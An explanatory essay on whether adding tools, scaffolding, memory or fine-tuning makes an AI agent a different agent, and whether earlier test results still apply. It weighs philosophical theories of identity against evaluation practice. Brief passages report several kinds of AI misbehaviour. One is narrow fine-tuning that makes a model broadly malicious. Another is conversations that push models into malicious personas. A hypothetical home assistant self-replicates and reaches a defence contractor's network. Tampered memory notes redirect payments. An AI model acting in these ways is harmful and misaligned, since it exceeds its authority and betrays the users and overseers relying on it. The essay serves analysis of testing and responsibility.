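# Does giving an AI agent new tools or scaffolding make it a different agent?

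## What can change in an AI agent, and what "the same agent" means

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by combining a trained language model with programs that turn some of the model's text into actions, such as a web search, a file edit or a bank transfer. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" during a task, rather than following a fixed script. A couple of years earlier, most people knew such models only as chatbots, which answer a question and stop.

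Developers keep changing agents after testing and releasing them. They connect new tools, rewrite the instructions, add a memory of past sessions or train the model further, and the product often keeps its name. Anyone who relied on the original tests then faces a philosophical question, whether the altered system is still the agent that was tested, and a practical one, whether the test results still apply to it.

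### How an agent works

A language model is a large neural network that takes in a text and computes how it might continue. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine which continuations are more probable, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. However capable the network is, it outputs only text, so it can produce the sentence "I have paid the invoice" without any money moving.

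A model's scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that connects it to the world. The scaffold builds the model's prompts (the texts that the model continues), runs the model in a loop and passes on its actions. A tool is a function that the model can call to get information or to act, such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service. To call a tool, the model writes structured text with the tool's name and the necessary details, and the scaffold carries out the call.

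Suppose a company has an invoice assistant that starts as a chatbot. An employee pastes in an invoice and asks whether the total matches the order, and the assistant answers. The company tests this version and is satisfied. Some months later, the company adds a payment tool, and an employee pastes in an invoice and types "Pay this." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that follows a request in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the invoice assistant would go through much the same steps.

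1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, a statement of what the agent has permission to do, and the employee's message.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces text. Here the text is a tool call: pay this firm, this amount, to this account.
3. The scaffold recognises the call, checks it against the permissions and sends it to the payment service, which returns an error because the account number does not exist.
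4. The scaffold adds the call and the error to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text.
5. The model produces either another tool call, which starts the cycle again, or an ordinary message. In this case it is a message asking the employee for the right account number, and the turn ends.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls before that final message appears.

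Everything the model works from arrives in the prompt. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that the interface to the company's models is stateless, so a model has no access to earlier turns unless the harness sends them again. A conversation is therefore continuous only because the scaffold keeps its text and resends it, and that text can change. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Tools also enter the prompt, first as descriptions and later as results, so a new tool changes the text the model works from as well as expanding what the agent can do.

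### The parts of a configuration

A configuration is one particular combination of parts, and a list of six entries captures it:

(model weights, instructions, scaffold, tools, memory, permissions)

The invoice assistant as first tested has a model's weights, a page of instructions about invoices, and a simple scaffold that relays messages. It has no tools and no memory of earlier sessions, and it may only answer. An upgrade is any change to this setup meant to make the agent more capable, and the company plans four.

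| Upgrade | Entry it alters | What usually changes with it | New weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A payment tool | Tools | Permissions, and instructions on when to pay | No |
| (b) A planning loop with sub-agents | Scaffold | Instructions for each sub-agent | No |
| (c) Persistent memory | Memory | The scaffold, which must save notes and load them again | No |
| (d) Fine-tuning on company records | Model weights | Nothing, in principle | Yes |

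In the planning loop, the scaffold first runs the model to draft a plan, then hands the steps to sub-agents, which are further runs of a model with their own prompts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent in which each sub-agent starts with an empty message history and can use only the tools on its own list. Persistent memory is text or data from earlier sessions that the scaffold gives the model in later ones. It can be as simple as a folder of notes. Fine-tuning is training that changes a model's weights after its main training.

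Of the four, only fine-tuning touches the weights. After upgrades (a), (b) and (c) the network is number for number the one that the company tested, although its new prompts may have little in common with the old ones. (A developer can also replace the model outright, which puts a different set of weights at the head of the list.)

Permissions need a separate entry because the same tool can come with very different limits. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set an action to always run, to wait for approval or to stay blocked. An assistant that needs a clerk's approval for every transfer poses a different risk from one that makes them unattended, even if both have exactly the same tools. Permissions also exist in two places. Codex's prompt describes the sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run, while software outside the model enforces the restriction. Bolin adds that this sandbox covers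 only Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own safeguards. A developer can change the prompt's description of the sandbox without changing the restriction, or the other way round.

Writers in the field divide up the parts of an agent differently, which causes some confusion. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* uses "scaffolding" only for assembling the agent before the first prompt, and "harness" for the software that runs it afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts tools as part of the scaffolding. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, "harness" means the instructions and guardrails. A claim that two tests used "the same scaffold" can therefore leave unclear whether the agent had the same tools in both. Listing the scaffold and tools separately makes it possible to say which of them a developer changed.

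### One agent, or two that are exactly alike

"The same" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Identity* distinguishes qualitative identity, which is likeness and comes in degrees, from numerical identity, which holds only between a thing and itself. A poodle and a Great Dane are alike in being dogs. Two poodles are more alike, but they are still two animals. We count things by numerical identity. If the company installs the invoice assistant on two servers with identical configurations, the installations are exactly alike, but there are two of them.

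An upgrade is the reverse case. The assistant with a payment tool is plainly different from the assistant without one, but whether they are one agent or two is an open question. It is a question about identity over time, which concerns whether something that exists now is the same thing as something that existed earlier. Identity at one time is simpler. It concerns whether, for example, the accounts and purchasing departments are using a single assistant today.

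Identity over time has puzzled philosophers since antiquity because almost all of them accept Leibniz's Law: if x and y are one thing, then whatever is true of x is true of y (x = y → ∀F(Fx → Fy)). The law seems to rule out change, because an assistant that lacks a payment tool in March could not be the same assistant as one that has the tool in April. Philosophers usually resolve this by attaching times to the properties. The same assistant can lack a payment tool in March and have one in April, just as a pan can be cold at noon and hot at one.

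This shows that a thing can survive change, but not which changes it can survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), Aristotle distinguished accidental changes, which a thing survives, from essential ones, which end its existence. A house survives a coat of paint but ceases to exist if it burns to the ground. Which changes are essential depends on the kind of thing, and there is no agreed account of what kind of thing an AI agent is.

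The Ship of Theseus shows how hard the judgement can get. The owners of a ship replace its planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left. Meanwhile, somebody collects the old planks and builds a second ship from them. There is a case for calling either ship the original, the first because of its unbroken history and the second because of its material. They cannot both be the original, because then they would be the same ship as each other, and they are two different ships.

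The case is easy to create in software. If the company replaces every entry in the assistant's configuration over three years, including the model, an engineer could then reinstall the archived original on a spare server. The old test report would describe the assistant on the spare server. That is much easier to establish than which of the two is the assistant the company first tested, which philosophers could debate at length.

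### Is it the same agent, and do the test results carry over?

An earlier test result carries over if it still holds for the changed configuration. People tend to confuse this question about evidence with the question of identity, treating sameness as a reason to keep the old results and difference as a reason to discard them.

Whether an agent is still the same agent doesn't determine whether it needs a new test. A woman who learns to drive is the same person as before, but no licensing authority would accept her school certificates in place of a driving test. Driving gives her new ways to do harm, and her earlier record is little evidence of how well she drives. Two copies of a program are separate things, yet one test may be enough for both if they run under similar conditions.

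For example, someone may be quite sure that the invoice assistant is the same agent after upgrade (a) and still have no direct evidence about how it handles money, because it had no access to money before the upgrade. Some of the old findings may still hold. If testers established that the assistant reads totals correctly from a scanned page, adding a payment tool gives little reason to doubt that. So evaluators have to weigh each finding separately, even though "the same agent" sounds like a single verdict on all of them.

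Engineers already treat the matter this way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, recommends regression tests, which developers rerun to catch anything a change has broken. The guide describes their purpose with the question "Does the agent still handle all the tasks it used to?" The words "it used to" imply that the agent is the same one before and after the change, but developers still test whether it can do those tasks.

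The model is only one part of an agent's configuration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a safe model is not enough for a safe agent, since the prompts, tools and environment need safe design too. An agent may therefore still be unsafe even if its model passes safety tests by itself.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Testers look at both an agent's capabilities and its propensities, and an upgrade may change one without changing the other. A capability is something an agent can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is what an agent tends to do when it has the choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that can find the best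 allocation of staff to tasks but regularly produces a worse one because of a bias about age or gender.

More capability generally means more success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. An invoice assistant with too little risk aversion would pay forged invoices, while one with too much would delay legitimate payments such as rent. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) put 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power, on a scale from −3 to +3. Each test item has a lower and an upper bound, and a system should succeed on the item when its propensity is within those bounds, as long as nothing else about the system matters to that item.

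Researchers produce test subjects at different points on such a scale by prompting a model differently, without changing its weights. A propensity measured this way is a property of the weights and instructions together, so it may change when a developer rewrites the instructions.

The invoice assistant's ability to spot a duplicate invoice is a capability, while its tendency to pay a doubtful invoice or stop to ask is a propensity. The chatbot tests could offer only indirect evidence of that propensity, such as what the assistant wrote when a tester described the situation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI models requires developers to consider propensities and "affordances" as well as capabilities. Affordances are roughly what a model's surroundings allow it to do. Adding a payment tool changes the assistant's affordances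 at once, whether or not it also changes its capabilities or propensities.

### Three views of what stays the same

In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) describe an agent as a language model inside a scaffold of prompts, memory and tools, and remark that it is unclear how much, and in what way, such an agent can change before it is no longer the same one. Everyday usage does not settle the question. Anthropic writes of "the same agent" on a corporate laptop and on a personal phone, where it can access different data, but explains in its testing guide that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

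On one view, the agent is essentially the model, so an upgraded agent is the same agent with more equipment. On another, the agent is the whole configured system, so changing any entry in the list makes it a different agent. On a third, whether it is the same agent depends on why someone is asking. Ferrario (2025) develops a version of this third view in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, where the answer depends on what a system is for and how far it can be trusted to do it.

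## The view that it is the same agent with more equipment

On this view, the agent is the model, and tools, scaffold and memory are things the agent uses. If a company connects its invoice assistant to a payment service, staff will probably talk about it in this way. They will say that the assistant can pay invoices now, much as they would say that a colleague has a company card.

1. An agent is the agent it is because of its values and habits of choice: what it aims at, what risks it takes, when it stops to ask.
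2. Those values and habits are in the model's weights, because training put them there.
3. A new tool or scaffold leaves the weights alone.

If all three are true, an upgrade such as the payment tool changes what the agent can do, but not who it is.

Many people talk as if an agent stays the same when it gets new tools, but few philosophers defend that view. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys proposals about which part of an AI system might have a mind, and adds two more. It reports that philosophers who ask this question tend to pick something smaller than the model.

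Still, the second premise has support. Developers spend much of a model's later training giving it the character of a helpful assistant, and that character appears across conversations. Researchers have also found directions in a network's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Pushing the activity along one of them changes the model's behaviour in almost any context. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it malicious when it gives medical advice or discusses politics. Beckmann and Butlin argue that such narrow training could hardly have created malice this broad, so the weights must already have contained it.

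### Disposition and opportunity

The argument depends on distinguishing a disposition, a tendency to do something if certain conditions arise, from the opportunity to show it. For example, a glass is fragile even if nothing ever hits it.

Suppose a clerk has checked invoices at a firm for six years, and the firm then authorises her to sign payments of up to £5,000. In the first month, she pays a friend's company ahead of everyone else. Her colleagues would still see her as the same employee, and would probably conclude that she had always been inclined to favour her friends but had lacked the means.

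A model's disposition can be written as a function p_w(y | x), which is fixed by the weights w and gives the probability that the model continues a prompt x with a text y. Adding a payment tool adds a description to x and lets the scaffold act on some of the texts y, but it doesn't change p_w. The model is a better example than the clerk in one respect, because years of signing payments might make her careless, whereas a year of making payments wouldn't change the model's weights.

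A tester can accept all of this and still not know what the disposition is. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal responsibility for AI agents, compares a model in training to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating indoors. The puppy may have learned only to spare the living room, and may urinate in the bedroom once it can get in. Opening the bedroom door then reveals that the owner was wrong about what the puppy had learned, without changing the puppy. Testers who rely on the invoice assistant's old tests could be wrong about the assistant in the same way.

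### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

One objection is that a tool in constant use becomes part of the agent. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar claim about people, using the case of a man whose notebook serves as his memory. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply that arguments of this kind commit a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a thing is part of a mind because it is closely connected to one. A pencil does not start thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 when a mathematician holds it, and the neurons that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle.

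Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, grant that a brain and its tools can be jointly responsible for a result. A spinning bowling ball and the alley together bring down the pins, yet the ball's spinning does not extend into the alley. By the same reasoning, the fact that a model and a payment service together produce a payment doesn't show that the service is part of the agent.

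This blocks one bad inference, but it does not show that tools are never parts of an agent. Fred Adams and Aizawa themselves allow that artificial cells in a person's retina could one day belong to that person's cognitive processes. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They think the useful question is under what conditions cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system, and they answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means.

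Defenders of the equipment view also cannot adopt the rest of Adams and Aizawa's theory, which says that a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning does not derive from convention or from other things that already have meaning. Adams and Aizawa class computers with pencils and telescopes, as things that minds interact with. Applied consistently, the theory might well put the language model outside the mind along with its tools.

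Another weakness of the analogy is that the pencil is a fair match for the payment tool but a poor one for the scaffold. A mathematician without a pencil is still a mathematician and can do sums in her head, whereas a model without a scaffold cannot act at all.

### Where Beckmann and Butlin draw the boundary

Beckmann and Butlin give the weights an important role because of how models process text. A model handles text in small units called tokens. For each token, it stores vectors (lists of numbers) that record what it has computed so far, and it uses them to process later tokens. When Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, makes its prediction at the 101st token, it draws on 64,000 separate streams of this information (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions).

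Some of these streams carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for the word "rabbit" became active before the model had written the first word of the line. Suppose the system switches to a different model partway through the line, after the words "His hunger". The new model receives the text but cannot use the stored vectors, which work only in the network that computed them. It has to process the whole transcript again, and it may end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two minds in succession. They think continuity can survive a move to another server running the same model, because that server rebuilds nearly identical vectors.

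So on their account, changing the weights matters in a way that changing the hardware does not. They do not discuss tools or scaffolds, but their account could be extended to tools. A tool's result is just more text for the same network to process, which suggests that using a new tool would not bring in a new mind.

Their account also departs more basically from the equipment view, because it treats the same weights as necessary for the same mind but not enough. The first candidate they defend is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation. Two employees who use the invoice assistant at the same moment are then dealing with two instances, and a conversation in April involves a different instance from one in March even if the company has changed nothing in between.

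The model-persona view, one of the alternatives that Beckmann and Butlin take seriously, is closer to the equipment view. It holds that a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce its behaviour while a particular persona is active. A single helpful-assistant mind could then be present on every server that runs the model. Beckmann and Butlin add that if training ever removed all the other personas, there would be one mind per model, "effectively rehabilitating the model view". They offer this as a limiting case, and current models can still adopt other personas.

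Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) also place the boundary at the instance, according to Beckmann and Butlin's account of their manuscript *What Does ChatGPT Want?* They start from interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define as the doctrine that a system has attitudes such as beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. A model as a whole fails this test because it behaves too differently from one conversation to another, but an instance does better. Goldstein and Lederman say an instance desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt gives it. If the company changes the assistant's instructions from "query every discrepancy" to "pay on time", some of those desires change while the weights stay the same.

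Other philosophers think that what we talk to can survive even a change of model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes it to be a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread. Keeling and Street, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate the character we talk to in the exchange between user and model, so several models can sustain the same character in turn.

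### One set of weights, many characters

The second premise is harder to defend when a developer rewrites the instructions, since this can turn a patient assistant into a brusque one. Keeling and Street note that a prompt typically specifies the character, although fine-tuning may give the model a default one.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment in which a model's description of itself changed although its weights did not. They gave Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model, a conversation of a kind that leads it to describe itself as conscious. They then shifted the vectors stored from the model's own earlier turns by about 15% in the direction associated with the ordinary assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original vectors and a "language model" every time with the shifted ones. The result is preliminary and comes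 from one model, but it fits Arbel and colleagues' broader claim about goals. They list six sources of an agent's goals, three of which (the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment) lie outside the weights.

A defender can reply that most of these characters are only roles. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, which suggests that the assistant keeps its values while playing the role. This reply works for shallow role-play, but it doesn't cover the cases, which they also report, in which a carefully built conversation pushes a model fully into a malicious persona without any fine-tuning.

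A second reply is that p_w covers every prompt, so the weights contained the brusque assistant and the ghost all along. This is true, but it makes the second premise much less interesting. When we call the clerk honest, we mean that people can rely on her in the office. If the agent's character includes everything its model would do under any prompt, the company can know "who it is" and still know very little about how it will treat the next invoice.

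The best reply is probably that an individual can survive a change of character. Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain. Friends said he was "no longer Gage", but people usually understand the case as one man living through an accident. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) makes the general point that the bearer of a character may persist when the character changes, and that different bearers may share a character. Perhaps the weights are the bearer that persists when an AI agent's character changes. But a defender who replies this way gives up the first premise, because if an agent can lose its values and still be the same agent, its values don't make it that agent. The defender then needs some other reason for choosing the weights over the conversation or the whole product.

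### How much can the weights change?

A different problem is that the view, read strictly, implies that any change to the weights produces a new agent, even a change to the last decimal place of one weight among 70 billion. A company that fine-tuned its assistant every night would therefore have a new agent every day.

The view can't be repaired by counting models with weights w and w′ as the same agent whenever ‖w′ − w‖ < ε, because identity is transitive. If A is the same agent as B, and B is the same agent as C, then A is the same agent as C. A hundred small updates, each within the tolerance, can add up to a network far outside it, and the rule would then make the first and last models both the same agent and different agents. Distance is also a poor measure of what matters on this view, since a brief fine-tune on a narrow task can shift a model's character broadly.

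A defender could instead say that an agent stays the same through any chain of small steps. Derek Parfit treated human psychological continuity similarly, as overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and intentions. But if two companies fine-tune copies of one model for different jobs, small steps link each result to the original. This view would count both results as the original agent, even though they are plainly two agents.

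Perhaps similar dispositions are enough to make it the same agent. Keeling and Street leave open whether two "sufficiently similar" models could sustain one continuous mind, such as a large model and a smaller one distilled from it (trained to imitate it). The smaller model has fewer weights, so anyone who accepts it as the same agent can't be identifying the agent with its weights.

A still more awkward case comes from Beckmann and Butlin, who point out that a simple fine-tune can learn to add a constant vector b to the network's internal activity each time it runs. Suppose v is the direction for some trait and b = αv. The fine-tune then does exactly what engineers do when they "steer" a model by adding αv while it runs, without changing its weights. The two versions would respond identically to every prompt. On the equipment view, the fine-tuned version is a new agent and the steered version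 is the old one, and it is hard to see what could justify the difference.

### The four upgrades

The view is clearest in the case of the payment tool, where it holds that the assistant is the same agent with a new opportunity, like the clerk with signing authority.

Adding the planning loop also leaves the agent the same, provided that every sub-agent runs on the same model. The sub-agents are then one agent working on several tasks, and when one run reviews another's plan, the agent is checking its own work. If the scaffold sends the simpler steps to a cheaper model, the product contains at least two agents under one name. According to Arbel and colleagues, what looks like a single agent is already often an ensemble of this sort.

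Persistent memory is a harder case for this view. On this view, the agent's notes are equipment, like a diary, so the company could delete three years of them without removing any part of the agent. Most people would not say that about a colleague's memories.

Applied strictly, the view implies that fine-tuning an assistant on company records produces a new agent, even if the model learns only the firm's cost codes, while giving it access to money does not. A company that used this view to decide what to retest would prioritize the fine-tuning, even though the access to money needs testing more.

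No observation could refute a decision to use the word "agent" for the weights. The claim that habits of choice are in the weights is easier to test, at least if it means that those habits stay the same when the equipment changes. Testers could give two versions of the assistant the same model, instructions and invoices, add the payment tool to only one, and have both do a task the tool doesn't help with, such as flagging duplicate invoices. A third version with an irrelevant tool would show whether any extra text in the prompt has the same effect. If the assistant with the payment tool reliably flags fewer duplicates than the other two, the tool has changed a habit without giving the assistant any new way to act on it, which would count against the view. A defender could still insist that the weights contained this tendency all along, but then the claim is compatible with any result and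 doesn't help predict what the assistant will do with its next tool.

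## The view that the whole configured system is the agent

The company's invoice assistant needs its model to read invoices and its scaffold to deliver them to the model. Some people conclude that the agent that reads, decides and pays is the whole system, and that the model is one part of it, as an engine is part of a car. On this view, changing a part might produce a different agent.

On the strict version of this view, the agent is identical to its exact configuration, so adding a payment tool makes a new agent, and so does correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions. On a looser version, the agent is a system whose configuration can change. Most writers who locate the agent outside the model hold something closer to the looser version, but they disagree about which changes make a new agent.

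### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers make the main philosophical case for counting equipment as part of an agent in *The extended mind* (1998). They start with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Using a button to turn a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in one's head takes about 1,000. Players often use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that performs the same rotation. The implant's work would seem to be part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their general rule, which philosophers now call the parity principle, is that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

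Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook. They add Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are the same.

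The Twin Otto case is easy to reproduce in software. Suppose the company runs two copies of the invoice assistant with the same weights and instructions, but one copy's notes contain a supplier's old account number. Someone examining only the weights could not predict which copy would send money to the wrong account. This is probably the best argument for the whole-system view, because it shows that explaining what an agent does can require parts outside the model. Clark and Chalmers extend the point to the self and conclude that Otto himself is a combination of a biological organism and outside resources.

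Adams and Aizawa would reply that a close connection to a mind doesn't make the notebook part of one. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, it doesn't follow that changing a part makes a new agent. Otto remains the same person even though he writes in his notebook every day. Clark and Chalmers also imagine people plugging extra memory modules into their brains. They count a module's work as thinking from the moment it is plugged in, but don't suggest that the person becomes someone new. Their argument is about what an agent consists of at a given moment, and leaves open which parts it can gain or lose while remaining the same agent.

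### Search, payments and memory

Clark and Chalmers list four features of the notebook that make it reasonable to credit Otto with beliefs:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

They have doubts about the fourth, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

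A web search tool meets these criteria poorly. The model can often answer without searching, and it has good reason not to trust a stranger's page automatically. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail several of the criteria for most people. A tool that looked up the company's own list of approved suppliers before every answer would meet them much better.

The conditions hardly apply to the payment tool, because it isn't mainly used to store information, so the parity principle is more useful here. Clark and Chalmers borrow a distinction between actions that make a problem easier to think about, such as turning a Tetris shape to see if it fits, and actions that simply change the world, such as plugging a hole in a dam. Paying an invoice is the second kind of action. The payment tool might still be part of the assistant in the way that a hand is part of a person, but the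 argument from Otto gives little support for that.

Persistent memory fits the conditions best. If the scaffold puts the notes into every prompt, the assistant can't forget to look at them, so they are more dependable than Otto's notebook. The notes are also there because an earlier run of the model wrote them. The trust condition is less certain to hold, since a developer may instruct the model to check each note against the accounts. If an outsider edits the file, the fourth condition fails, possibly without anyone noticing. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe what somebody else had written in his notebook, but decline to give a general answer.

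### Chalmers on conversation threads

Almost three decades later, Chalmers asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons he gives for rejecting the model itself as the answer. A model is an abstract function, which could exist without ever running. It stays the same throughout a conversation, unlike the thing that runs it. And its behaviour varies too much between conversations, an objection that Goldstein and Lederman share. The hardware isn't a better answer, because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, on chips that are also handling other people's conversations.

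That leaves the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the hardware is. Chalmers rejects this too, because a service can change models partway through, for example by sending a hard question to a slower reasoning model, while the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. He therefore identifies what the user is talking to with a thread, a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition of a successor as an instance that the system gives an earlier instance's conversational history as context.

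The successor relation is roughly a memory relation, and Chalmers compares his account to psychological theories of personal identity, which tie a person's identity to memories and other mental states rather than to a body. He illustrates this with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate personalities at work and at home. He credits a thread with "quasi-beliefs" without assuming that it is conscious. Quasi-beliefs only have to make sense of a system's behaviour, so a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them too.

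On Chalmers's thread account, if the company switches the invoice assistant to a new model while an employee is talking to it, she is still talking to the same thing. If she closes the conversation and opens another, she is talking to something new, even though the configuration hasn't changed. Adding a payment tool halfway through a conversation doesn't change what she is talking to, because the history still passes from one instance to the next. This account therefore conflicts with the equipment view on whether a new model makes a new agent, and with the strict whole-system view on almost every point.

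Persistent memory is harder to classify. A new session receives the assistant's notes but not the conversation they came from, so on a literal reading of the definition it begins a new thread. If memory is what matters, though, good notes might be enough to continue the old one. Codex already shortens the history of long conversations, and few users would say they were talking to something else afterwards. The definition also allows branching, because a system could send one history to two instances, and both would be successors.

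Beckmann and Butlin think that a new model means a new mind, but they admit this is debatable, since brain surgery could conceivably replace a person's mental states just as suddenly. Congdon goes further and imagines a system that alternates between two companies' models at every token. Congdon hasn't tried this but expects the text to stay coherent, and suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist only token by token. But threads were introduced because something seems to last through a conversation, and this view would abandon that reason.

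In a more troublesome example from Congdon, a user tells a chatty assistant to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The conversation history continues without a break, but the character the user was talking to is gone. If the thread is still the same interlocutor, then an interlocutor can remain the same even when its behavior changes completely.

### Keeping the records and replacing the model

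Chalmers was mainly concerned with conversations. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, consider an agent that somebody keeps for years while changing computers, chat apps and models. They write the part that has to last as

P = (I, M, B)

where I is an identity record, with such things as the agent's name, relationships and values, M is its private memory, including unfinished work, and B is its "body", the versioned code together with its prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the harness that runs it and the host computer are all replaceable. This almost reverses the equipment view, because the tools belong to the agent and the model is something it uses.

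Under their rules, adding a payment tool is an "evolution" of the body, so the agent stays in the same line of descent and gets a new version number. Moving to another model is a "migration", which must leave the identity record and the body unchanged. It may add to the memory but not reset it. A copy on a second server shares the agent's history but has no authority to act as its sole continuation. To prevent two hosts from using that authority at once, the old host stops work before the new one starts. Each transfer also raises a counter, so the software can reject actions that carry an old number.

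Zhao and Zhao tested this on a working agent. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, replaced Codex and an OpenAI model with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5, and then switched its chat app from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, its memory and 22 old task numbers survived. In a separate study, they sent agents with a half-finished calculation from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five control runs that stayed on one machine. A human operator helped pass the messages, and the tasks were simple arithmetic.

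These results show that an agent's records can survive a change of model. Zhao and Zhao's definition of an agent implies that the agent survives too, but they make no claim about metaphysical identity. They also do not claim that the agent will behave the same way afterwards. They point out that an authorised successor may behave differently, and that an unauthorised copy may answer every question about its identity correctly. The company could therefore truthfully log "same agent" even if the new model pays invoices that the old one would have queried.

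### Measuring what persists

Perrier and Bennett look for identity in what an agent is like. They describe an agent at each time t by a set of attributes, such as its role or its goals, and define its identity over a period T as

I_A = { a_i : d(a_i,t , a_i,t′) ≤ ε for all t and t′ in T }

Here d is the distance between two descriptions of an attribute, and ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. An agent's identity is the set of attributes that stay nearly the same throughout the period. If the invoice assistant keeps its role all year but becomes much readier to pay, its identity for that year includes its role but not its caution. Extending the period can remove attributes from the set but never add any.

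Perrier and Bennett propose five scores. Identifiability measures whether an agent gives the expected account of who it is each time a tester starts it. Continuity concerns memory within a session, and persistence concerns stability from one session to the next. Consistency is giving matching answers to reworded questions, and recovery is returning to normal after a disturbance. The continuity score is the simplest:

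C = correct recalls ÷ recalls tested

In their example, a tester tells the agent at step 1 that its ID is 2934 and asks for the ID at step 4. If the tester checks four such facts and the agent gets three right, C = 3/4. The score describes the whole system, since the model can give the right ID only if the scaffold supplies the earlier text again. The same weights could score 1 with one scaffold and 0 with another.

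Perrier and Bennett ran their trials on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, so the results are a poor guide to current agents. Identifiability was zero in all five of the first experiments, although they accept that a less strict matching rule could change this. In a test of persistence, agents scored perfectly with and without a memory of the previous session but planned better without it, so equal persistence scores did not guarantee equal performance on the next task.

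### Who answers for an act, and whose goals it served

Arbel and colleagues need to identify agents to decide who is legally responsible when one causes harm. They distinguish two tasks. Establishing "thin" identity means connecting each action to the human who should answer for it. Establishing "thick" identity, which is much harder, means sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can deter the systems themselves. The payment tool hardly affects thin identity, because the assistant's actions trace back to the same company before and after the upgrade.

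They explain why with two cases that differ only in the goals of identical twins, Anna and Betty. In both, Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes while Betty keeps committing them, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

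AI systems create the same problem on a larger scale. In another of their examples, a home assistant meant to speed up the Wi-Fi starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open models to examine the router. Months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Counting models and counting copies give different numbers of agents, but neither count identifies which systems a penalty would deter. If the systems were all pursuing one goal, they may have been a single agent spread over several models.

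Copies of one model can also be separate agents. A buyer and a supplier might use copies of the same model to negotiate an invoice, one trying to lower the price and the other to raise it. Even copies with identical instructions can be separate agents if each has the goal of being the one that helps the user, just as a climber who wants to reach a summit doesn't achieve that goal when her friend gets there.

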